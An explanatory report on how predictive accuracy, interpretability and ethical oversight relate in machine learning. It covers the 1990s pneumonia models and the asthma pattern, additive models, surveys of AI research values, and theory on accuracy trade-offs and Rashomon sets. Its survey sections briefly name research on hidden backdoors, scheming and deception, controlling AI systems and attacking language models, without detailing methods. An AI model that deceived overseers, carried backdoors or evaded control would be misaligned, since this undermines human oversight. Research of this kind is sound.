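# Predictive performance, interpretability and ethical oversight in AI research

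## What do prediction, interpretability and ethical oversight mean, and how do they interact?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives a model from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are likely to die, lenders to estimate who will repay, and courts to estimate who will reoffend. Researchers want a model to have good predictive performance, meaning that its outputs match outcomes in data it was not trained on. Many also want interpretability, meaning that a person can understand how the model gets from its inputs to its output. Ethical oversight covers the checks that people and institutions use to detect, correct and answer for harm or injustice from an AI system.

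### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, a large project spanning several institutions used machine learning to help decide which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit and which it could safely treat as outpatients. Each candidate model estimated a patient's probability of dying. Neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple units with many adjustable weights, gave the most accurate estimates. But the project chose logistic regression, an older method that multiplies each input by one weight and adds up the results.

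*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of a method that produced written rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the average pneumonia patient. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that kept their death rate low.

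The project could have corrected how the neural networks handled asthma, for instance by retraining them without that input. It did not do so because the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, and no one could find these simply by inspecting the networks. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and therefore looked safe to send home.

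Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained newer models on one of the project's datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, and had 46 inputs per patient, including age, medical history, vital signs, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, measuring performance by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

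| Model | Readable by a person? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Generalised additive model (one curve per input) | Yes | 0.854 |
| The same with some two-input terms | Yes | 0.858 |
| Random forest (votes of many decision trees) | No | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | No | 0.849 |

The margins are small and the paper gives no error range for them, so the exact ranking matters less than the finding that the readable models performed about as well as the others. The neural networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, which would put them roughly level with the best additive model. On another pneumonia dataset their lead was much larger, 0.86 against 0.77, so readable models should not be expected to perform as well on every problem.

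The additive model also contained the asthma pattern, shown in a graph on which asthma lowered the risk score. An analyst could set that term to zero without changing the others. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The curve for heart rate hardly changed between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that the data contained no rates in that range because normal readings had apparently been entered as zero.

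Predicted risk also fell suddenly above the age of 100. *GAM Changer* (2021), which describes a tool for editing additive models, reports the same pattern in a random forest and in XGBoost, a popular boosting program, where it is harder to detect. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues used the tool with a physician to repair the pneumonia model. They raised the score of the oldest patients to match that of slightly younger ones. The edit affected 28 patients in the sample, moved two survivors into the high-risk class, and reduced accuracy by 0.0004. They also flattened the asthma term, which they considered a cautious edit because asthma arguably should raise the score.

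### Adding up one patient's risk

A generalised additive model (GAM) has the form

g(y) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

The inputs, such as age and temperature, are x₁ to xₘ. Each f is a curve fitted to one input, and its height at the patient's value is that input's contribution. The constant b sets the baseline. The predicted value y is here the probability of death, and the link function g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up. For probabilities, g is usually the log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), and the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts a total score s back to a probability. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

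An extended version, often written GA2M, adds terms for pairs of inputs:

g(y) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₘ(xₘ) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₁₃(x₁, x₃) + …

Each pair term is a surface that a person can view as a heat map. The pneumonia model by Caruana and colleagues has 56 terms, one for each of its 46 inputs and ten for pairs chosen from the 1,035 possible. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used model of this family, learns its curves and surfaces with boosted decision trees. These are many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.

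A hypothetical patient is 86, has a temperature above 41.5°C and a history of asthma, and scores zero on every other term, which is each term's average across patients. Caruana and colleagues give a baseline of about −2.2, a score of +0.35 for age 86, and at least +1 for a fever that high. They show the asthma score only on a graph, so the −0.25 below is invented for illustration.

| Term | Contribution | Running score | Probability of death |
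|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |
| Asthma (illustrative) | −0.25 | −1.10 | 25% |

Deleting the asthma term returns this patient's predicted probability to 30%. A patient under 50 with the same fever and nothing else of note would score −2.20 − 0.27 + 1.00 = −1.47, a probability of 19%.

These sums fully describe how the model computes its output, but they don't explain the disease. The 46 inputs include no record of treatment, so the graphs don't show intensive care, and people who knew how hospitals handle asthma had to explain the asthma result. Caruana and colleagues also warn that if an analyst adds or drops an input and retrains the model, the curves for other inputs will change. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) suggest using this effect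 by adding an input for whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist. The retrained model would then probably show that asthma by itself is dangerous.

### Prediction, pattern discovery and explanation

The asthma pattern was good for prediction but useless as a guide to treatment. Statisticians had argued about that kind of gap long before. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, wrote that data analysis has two goals, to predict future responses and to learn how nature connects inputs to responses. Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. The data-modelling culture, an estimated 98% of them, assumes a form for the process that produced the data, such as a linear regression, and then checks the fit. The algorithmic culture treats the process as unknown and judges a model by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman belonged to the algorithmic culture and complained that conclusions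 from an assumed model are about the model, and hold for nature only if the model resembles it.

Breiman thought that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. But he denied that this was the choice to make, because the "goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." To support this, he analyzed data on 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 inputs each. A random forest misclassified 12.3% of cases, against 17.4% for logistic regression. Breiman then scrambled the values of one input at a time and found that the forest's performance suffered most for inputs 12 and 17. The weights of the logistic regression had pointed to inputs 7 and 11 instead, yet a logistic regression on input 12 alone misclassified only 15.7% of cases, fewer than the one that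 used all 19. The random forest, though harder to interpret, had given the better clue about which inputs mattered. This is an example of pattern discovery, which means finding regularities in data whether or not anyone can state or explain them.

A regularity still leaves its cause open. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, keeps the term "explanatory modelling" for the testing of causal hypotheses and "predictive modelling" for producing good outputs on new observations, with descriptive modelling, which only summarises data, as a further category. Explanation needs causes, where prediction can make do with associations. An explanatory modeller takes the form of the model from theory and looks back at hypotheses already on the table, while a forecaster can let the data pick the form and cares about cases still to come. They also want to minimise different errors. With squared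 error, the expected error of a prediction splits into parts:

expected error = Var(Y) + bias² + variance of the estimate

Var(Y) is noise that no model can remove. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and the last term comes from estimating the model on a limited sample. Someone testing a theory wants the bias as low as possible, while a forecaster wants the lowest total error and may do better with a model of the wrong form if it can be estimated more precisely from a small sample. Shmueli concludes that explanatory power and predictive accuracy are two separate dimensions, and that most models have some of each. Ptolemaic astronomy, for example, remained useful to navigators long after astronomers had proved its theory wrong.

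Shmueli writes about explaining the world, while most interpretability research explains models. Someone can understand exactly why a model gave an asthmatic patient a low score and still hold a false belief about asthma.

### Ways of being interpretable

Interpretability also covers several properties. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used the word for quite different things, and distinguished between them. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time, as with a short rule list. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, but there was no such guarantee for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote. *Interpretable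 ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's three properties, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The model is decomposable because each term is still a graph, but nobody can hold 4,000 graphs in mind. The researchers instead examined the six terms that counted most for each of three patients. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a large one may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

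Even a single graph can be hard to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that additive models fitted for accuracy often have curves and surfaces too jagged for a practitioner to check against established knowledge, and proposes constraining every term to one smooth hill or valley. Weld and Bansal focus on the user instead, calling a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in an input will change the output, and can reliably alter that response.

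A person can read and check the workings of an interpretable model. A black-box model is too complex to follow or is kept secret by its owner, so it needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. The explanation may be a sentence of text, a set of similar past cases, or a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for an output. Developers like post-hoc explanations because they can keep the black box and its accuracy, but an explanation can be plausible without matching the model's computation. Lipton compares this to college admissions, where praise for an applicant's "leadership" has served to disguise discrimination. An explanation is called faithful if it matches what the model computes. Researchers have to show that a post-hoc explanation is faithful, whereas an additive model's sum is faithful automatically.

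### The tasks of oversight

Ethical oversight consists of several jobs, done by different people at different times. Someone approves a system before it is used. A doctor or caseworker may check individual decisions. Auditors look at results over many cases, and people affected by a decision may contest it.

The decision not to use the neural networks in the 1990s was an approval decision. The project's researchers rejected them despite good test scores because the test patients had received the same pattern of care as the training patients, so the scores could not show what would happen once that care changed. Lipton sees this mismatch between what a test score measures and the consequences of deployment as the common root of demands for interpretability.

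Checking single decisions is usually called human oversight, in which a person monitors a system and can overrule or stop it. One of the three readmission patients had a predicted probability of 0.93, and the leading terms showed 40 hospital visits in all, 19 of them inpatient stays in the past year. A physician can compare this information with the patient's condition. A graph cannot show whether physicians make that comparison or fall into overreliance, following the advice when it is wrong.

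Auditors may not need the graphs. An outcome audit tests a system by its results across cases or groups, without examining its workings, and querying a model from outside is similar. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained models on data from a large stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated a subgroup's risk, some reversed a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump in a curve. The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, could only submit patient data and read the resulting predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script the researchers wrote to detect these kinds of flaw found all 24.

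Asthma in the pneumonia data was much like a reversed risk factor, so this kind of audit might well have caught it inside a neural network. Such audits also raise false alarms. Of the 1,089 checkable problems that GPT-6 Astra reported, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance, although most of those were real but small steps.

Lipton argues that an explanation helps a person contest a decision only if it makes claims that can be shown to be false, and if there is a way to change the decision when they are. In lending, the duty to explain decisions can also change the model itself. Two of the seven data scientists whom Wang and colleagues interviewed had to remove counterintuitive patterns from their models because lenders must give applicants reasons. In a practice model that the researchers gave them, applicants with very little debt scored lower. Five of the seven thought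 this made sense, since such people often have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one of them because a model should not "punish people with no debt".

### Three possible relations

Interpretability may help both oversight and prediction. Readable graphs helped researchers find the asthma pattern and others like it. They can also help prediction. One data scientist told Wang and colleagues that smoothing small bumps out of the curves had improved accuracy in deployment. If interpretability helps oversight in general, people who can read a model should catch more of its mistakes than people who see only its outputs.

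The goals may instead limit each other. The 1990s project gave up some accuracy for a model that people could inspect. If such a conflict were real, the best black box would be more accurate than the best interpretable model on the same data. This would depend on whether the Rashomon set, all the models whose error is close to the best, contains an interpretable one. Oversight can also lower measured accuracy, as the edit for the oldest patients did. That measurement is somewhat suspect, since a model tested on old records scores better if it reproduces the old pattern of care.

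Two goals may also be independent, so that success at one does not guarantee success at the other. In an example from *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), doctors withhold a treatment from patients who a model predicts will do badly. The patients then do badly, which makes the model look accurate. The paper shows that if a model's predicted risks match observed frequencies both in the historical data and after doctors begin to use it for treatment decisions, it is not useful for those decisions. If it had improved treatment, outcomes would have changed and the predictions would no longer match them. The asthma model would have failed in the opposite way. As Lipton points out, using it for triage would have taken away the aggressive care and made its predictions false. In both cases the harm comes from what doctors do with a prediction, and measuring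 it requires following patients after the model goes into use.

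## How much of AI research pursues each of these goals?

Several research teams have tried to measure what AI researchers aim for by reviewing large numbers of papers. Some counted the qualities that researchers praise in their own work, and others counted the subjects they study. Predictive performance is the most common value stated in influential papers, narrowly ahead of several others. The figures for interpretability and ethical oversight depend heavily on how each team defined those categories.

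### What authors say they value

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 papers line by line, choosing the most cited from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights, added other values as they came up, and marked every sentence that treated one of them as desirable.

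Authors appealed to performance, which includes accuracy and beating the previous best result, in 96% of the papers. They appealed to generalization, meaning good results on other data or tasks, in 89%, and to efficiency in 84%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. In 68% of the papers the authors named no societal need for the work, and in 98% they did not mention possible harm. They measured performance as correctness averaged over all predictions, weighted equally, so a model can score well and still fail a small group.

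These influential papers don't represent the whole field. Papers with record results may be cited more often, and the newest papers here date from 2019, before NeurIPS began to require statements about broader impacts. Judging values is also partly subjective. Pairs of readers double-checked 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of sentence labels, but only moderately on which values a whole paper expressed.

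The analysis took more than a year, which makes automation attractive. Birhane and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their labels and measured them by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses real cases or reports false ones. The classifiers scored about 0.5 or less on most values. They scored above 0.75 on the performance values, because authors express these with a few obvious words such as "accuracy". An automatic count may therefore detect performance more reliably than subtler aims.

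Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, had more success detecting ten broader values. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and built a word list for each value. They then applied the lists to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, covering 32 subfields of computer science, of which AI is only a part. F1 ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 on a test set of only about 310 sentences.

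Computer vision researchers stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. Interpretability is not one of the ten values, though some of it probably falls under "understanding" or "simplicity". Fairness, bias, privacy and ethics share one category. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that authors now state their values more clearly, so a rise in any one value is weak evidence that researchers changed what they worked on.

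### A classification of 69,290 papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified papers by subject rather than by values. They collected 69,344 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 69,290 that had a usable abstract. Machine learning conferences supplied 76.5% of them, conferences on language processing 21.1%, and three conferences on ethics and society 2.5%. An open-weight language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes. Silva and Oduro instructed it to choose safety or ethics when in doubt. A newer version of the model then reread the 8,374 papers in those two classes and dropped any in which safety or ethics was a side issue. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

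| Class | What it covers | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| AI ethics | Harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions | 4.6% | 6.0% |
| All other papers | Reliability and explanation of narrower or deployed models; general machine learning | 94.9% | 87.6% |

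The 2020 ethics figure and the bottom row are calculated from the paper's counts. Silva and Oduro do not report reliability and explanation separately from general machine learning, and the two classes together made up 87.9% of papers at the first screening. A comparison in their appendix implies that at least 830 papers, or 1.2%, were about reliability and explanation. The true share is probably much higher, because the comparison covers only papers that another team had selected by keyword.

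The number of papers accepted at the conferences nearly tripled, from 6,946 in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025. So the number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213, though their share rose only slightly. The number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282.

Interpretability papers increased from 19 to about 417, and from about 0.3% to 2.1% of all accepted papers. Their share of safety papers fell from 55.9% (of 34) to 32.5% (of 1,282) because other safety research grew even faster, above all work on attacking language models and constraining what they do.

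These figures cover only part of interpretability research. The safety class includes work that gives general insight into how models represent information or reason. Post-hoc explanations of ordinary predictive models belong to the reliability class, and explanations for people affected by a decision belong to the ethics class, where Silva and Oduro found just 31 papers. If the pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues had appeared at one of these conferences, it would probably have gone into the reliability class. But the study reported good predictions, a readable model and a danger to patients, and a scheme that gives each paper only one class cannot record that combination.

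Ethical oversight is just as hard to isolate. Fairness and discrimination account for 42.1% of ethics papers, and privacy and surveillance for 23.1%. The categories closest to oversight (accountability and transparency, governance and law, and auditing) total 555 papers, which is 13% of ethics research and 0.8% of the whole collection. The safety class includes another 113 papers on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check) and 13 on auditing and outside evaluation.

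Interpretability research seldom mentions the people whom oversight should protect. Only 2% of the interpretability papers in the safety class mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Safety papers use automated metrics more often than ethics papers do (93.8% compared with 68.5%), but they less often study people (1.1% compared with 10.5%) or audit a system (0.4% compared with 4.9%).

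### Definitions, coding errors and the political argument

Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety to match the policies of leading AI developers, which concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Their rules count defending a language model against inputs designed to fool it as safety research, but treat the same work on a narrow image classifier as reliability research. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who classified papers from overlapping conferences, used a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's screening put only 27.3% in that class. The two teams agreed far more on ethics, where the overlap was 81.1%.

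By Silva and Oduro's count, safety overtook ethics in 2025, but by only 69 papers, and coding errors could easily reverse that lead. When a second language model, Gemma 4, recoded a sample, it agreed with the original labels 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. One author then judged 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the original label in 96. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, though both could have made the same mistake. But errors of this size can hardly explain the growth from 34 papers to 1,282.

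Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, Silva and Oduro also argue that AI safety treats the interests of a Western elite as those of all humanity, and so leaves out anti-Blackness, the racism that devalues Black people in particular. They find little overlap between research on safety and research on race. Eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, and none names Black communities. Of the 254 papers focused on race, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, and only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

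Some of this separation follows from the coding rules, which assign most research on social bias in language models to ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and rely instead on vocabulary and place of publication, which they recorded independently of each paper's class. Those measures support the claim that the two literatures are separate, but they can't establish why. Silva and Oduro point to the safety movement's intellectual roots, which they trace to eugenics, but an ordinary division of labour between conferences could produce similar counts. Only 28 of the safety papers concern catastrophic risks, counting research on controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk.

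### How far safety and ethics research are separate

About 97.1% of the safety papers appeared at the machine learning and language conferences, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences. Ethics research is more widely spread, with 65.8% of it at the larger technical conferences. However, researchers who publish at the same conference do not necessarily discuss each other's work.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined whether 3,555 papers on AI ethics or AI safety discussed the other field. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the conferences AIES and FAccT, and the 1,780 safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna read the full texts, except for 19 papers that were unavailable. It scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how substantively the paper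 discussed the other field, and separately on how far it combined the concerns of both. The study classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning that they scored below 3 on both scales.

That figure includes papers that mention the other field in passing. By a stricter measure, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scores don't show whether researchers refused to discuss the other field or had no reason to. Someone working on hidden backdoors in a model, for example, may have no reason to write about discrimination in hiring.

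The two researchers checked 272 papers themselves. Their agreement with the model was modest at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not independent. Their choice of ethics papers may also exaggerate the divide. By Silva and Oduro's count, about two thirds of ethics papers appear at technical conferences, which this sample leaves out.

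The fields nevertheless work on many of the same problems, including flawed benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and opaque models. Ethics researchers tend to approach opacity by asking whether people get a suitable explanation of an automated decision and can act on it, while safety researchers more often study a model's internal parts to understand, monitor or control its behaviour. Both use post-hoc explanations such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected an output.

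The few papers that engage with the other field seldom work on transparency. Depending on the kind of engagement, 3% to 10% of them propose transparency as a remedy, compared with 19% of papers that do not engage. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Engagement is more common in research on which values an AI system should follow. About 31% of the papers that genuinely combine the fields address moral reasoning, compared with 10% of papers that do not engage.

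### Papers, effort and progress

None of these studies measures effort, since a paper counts once whether two people spent a month on it or a large team spent years. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops, journals and company reports, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints because new safety research often bypasses peer review. Counting papers also misses work that companies don't publish. This gap could be large, since 55% of the 2018 and 2019 papers in Birhane and colleagues' sample had an author from a company, up from 24% a decade earlier.

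A growing number of papers does not mean that methods are improving. Researchers have published thousands of papers on explainability but rarely tested whether anyone understood the explanations. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. A further search for phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" left 253 papers, which they read. Of these, 128 included an evaluation of a method with people, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic.

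The headline figure of 0.7% for human testing is almost certainly too low. The search did not include the word "study", so it would have missed an abstract that reported a "user study" unless the abstract also contained one of the listed phrases. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would bring the figure to only 7%. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five tested explanations with users. Human testing is uncommon by either measure, though the exact rate is unknown.

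Some explanations may not need testing with people. A scientist who uses one to find a physical principle can check the principle directly. Tests with people can show whether they understand an explanation, but not whether it is faithful to the model. Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

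## Why might an interpretable model predict less well, and why might it not?

Most research on explaining black-box models assumes that the black box predicts better than any model a person could read. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, illustrated this assumption in its call for proposals for the Explainable AI programme, with a chart on which methods lose accuracy as they become easier to explain. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. Rudin also questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with deep learning from 2018. A mathematical argument does support a trade-off, but only under conditions that the chart leaves out.

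### The cost of a smaller class

An analyst who insists on an interpretable model has fewer models to choose from. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) bases its analysis on that fact and does not fix a definition of interpretability. It calls the full class of models H and the interpretable part of it H_I. If H contains all decision trees, for example, H_I might contain those with at most four levels. The learning program picks whichever model makes the fewest errors on the training data.

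Every model in H_I is also in H, so the best fit to the training data within H is at least as good as the best fit within H_I. The same holds for the lowest possible error on new cases. If R(h) is the probability that model h misclassifies a new case, and R* is the lowest such probability in a class, then

R*(H) ≤ R*(H_I)

This would settle the matter if the program could always find the model with the lowest R. But it has only a sample to work from, and in a large class some models fit the sample well by luck. The error of the chosen model ĥ therefore has two parts:

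R(ĥ) = R*(H) + [R(ĥ) − R*(H)]

R*(H) is the approximation error, the lowest error that any model in the class can reach. The part in brackets is the estimation error, which comes from choosing a model on limited data. They play much the same roles as bias and variance in Shmueli's formula. Restricting the class can never lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error. By a standard bound, the estimation error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most proportional to

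√((d + log(1/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of training cases, and d is the VC dimension, which measures the capacity of the class as the largest number of cases its models can label in every possible way.

In the hypothetical example below, the best black-box model misclassifies 10% of new cases and the best interpretable model 12%. The class of black-box models has nine times the capacity, so its estimation error is about three times as large. Both estimation errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

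| Training cases | Error of the black box | Error of the interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% + 6% = 16% | 12% + 2% = 14% |
| 2,000 | 10% + 3% = 13% | 12% + 1% = 13% |
| 50,000 | 10% + 0.6% = 10.6% | 12% + 0.2% = 12.2% |

The interpretable model predicts better with 500 cases but worse with 50,000, because its approximation error is two points higher and more data cannot remove that difference. There would be no difference if the interpretable class contained a model as good as the best black box. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relation between accuracy and interpretability can occur, and they use this to explain why some studies found a trade-off and others found none.

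The penalty for a large class can be smaller than the bound allows, because the bound covers the worst model in the class and the program may select one that does much better on new data. Estimation error can also shrink faster, in proportion to d/m rather than its square root, if the class contains a nearly perfect model. Suppose that only the black-box class contains such a model, that the capacities are 9 for the black box and 1 for the interpretable model, and that there are 1,000 training cases. Ignoring constants, the estimation error is about 9/1,000, or 0.9%, for the black box and √(1/1,000), or 3.2%, for the interpretable model. The black box then does better on both parts of the error.

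The analysis also requires someone to decide, without looking at the training data, which models count as interpretable. It therefore doesn't cover an analyst who reads a fitted curve and then changes it, as Wang and colleagues did with the pneumonia model.

### Many good models

An interpretable model has no large handicap if one of the models close to the best happens to be readable. Breiman noticed that very different models often predict about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. For a class of models F, the Rashomon set is

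R(ε) = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

L(f) is the expected error of model f on new cases, f* is the best model in F, and ε is the chosen margin. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1% to 3% of accuracy as a typical margin. Nobody can measure L exactly, so researchers use the error on the training data instead.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. The set consists of the models in a class that predict nearly as well as the best one, and its share of the class is called the Rashomon ratio. In one of their examples, the class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are in the Rashomon set. Suppose that 526 of the 100,000 are simple and are scattered at random. The chance that the set contains at least one of them is about 1 − 0.99⁵²⁶, or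 99.5%. If the set held only 0.1% of the models, that chance would drop to about 41%, and raising it back to 99.5% would take 5,156 simple models.

An analyst could then search only the simple models. Suppose the best of the 100,000 models has an error of 20%, the margin is two points, and there are 10,000 training cases. By the paper's bound, the best simple model very probably misclassifies no more than 23.6% of the training cases. Because there are only 526 candidates, its error on new cases should be within about 2.5 points of its training error. The guarantee is fairly loose, since it allows an error of about 26%.

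The paper acknowledges that simple models are not really scattered at random. Another of its theorems instead assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it, and that the loss is smooth, so that models close to each other have similar errors. If the Rashomon set is then wide enough to hold several separate balls of radius δ, it contains at least one simple model for each ball.

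The assumption about distance is hard to meet when there are many inputs. A staircase with N steps can follow a steadily rising curve between 0 and 1 to within 1/(2N), so ten steps bring it within 0.05. For a function of d inputs on a fixed grid of N cells, the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving that error takes 2ᵈ times as many cells, or 1,024 times as many for ten inputs, and a decision tree that large would be impossible to read. This growth does not arise when the data follow an additive pattern, because a GAM then needs only one curve per input.

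Practitioners cannot easily check most of these conditions. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods on the same data as an indirect test. If all of them predict about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed.

### How noise enlarges the set

Rashomon sets are often large for tabular data from medicine, lending and criminal justice. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to noise, or randomness in the outcomes that the inputs can't explain. For instance, whether a released prisoner commits another crime may depend on whether they find a job.

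Noise in the outcomes can bring a simpler model into the set. In a hypothetical example, the best model misclassifies 5% of cases and the simpler one 10%, so a margin of three percentage points excludes the simpler model. If a random 20% of the outcomes then flip, the best model's error rate rises to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%, and the simpler one's to 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, which puts the simpler model just inside the set.

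Semenova, Chen and colleagues argue that noise leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise increases the variance of a model's loss (from about 0.05 to 0.18 for the best model in this example), which tends to widen the gap between results on training data and on held-out data. An analyst who notices the gap switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in that class comes close to the best one, so an even simpler model may do just as well.

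Experiments support several of these steps. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as trees became deeper or linear models used more inputs. When the researchers flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of trees in the Rashomon set rose on average. But a model can be close to the best shallow tree and still far from the best neural network. An analyst can rule this out only by finding that the simpler class of models predicts at least as well as the more complex class on held-out data. The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a later paper from the same group, likewise reports proofs only for specific cases.

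### Rudin's case and the COMPAS score

Rudin, a coauthor of all three of these Rashomon papers, wants people who make high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. One that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and Rudin argues that users who cannot tell which cases those are have no reason to trust the explanation or the black box.

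The best-known example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Its owner keeps the formula secret. CORELS, a program that searches for short rule lists, produced the following model from data on Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
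3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The rule list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data. CORELS minimises the share of misclassified training cases plus λ times the number of rules in the list. At λ = 0.01, each additional rule has to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point.

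COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error. The score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

The comparison between COMPAS and the rule list is weaker evidence about complex models than it may appear. Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine learning algorithm, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The rule list therefore matched the accuracy of a secret score that may not be the most accurate black box available. Rudin supports the wider claim about complex models with other studies of reoffending, in which standard and interpretable methods were about equally accurate. Two equally accurate models may also both be too inaccurate to use in court.

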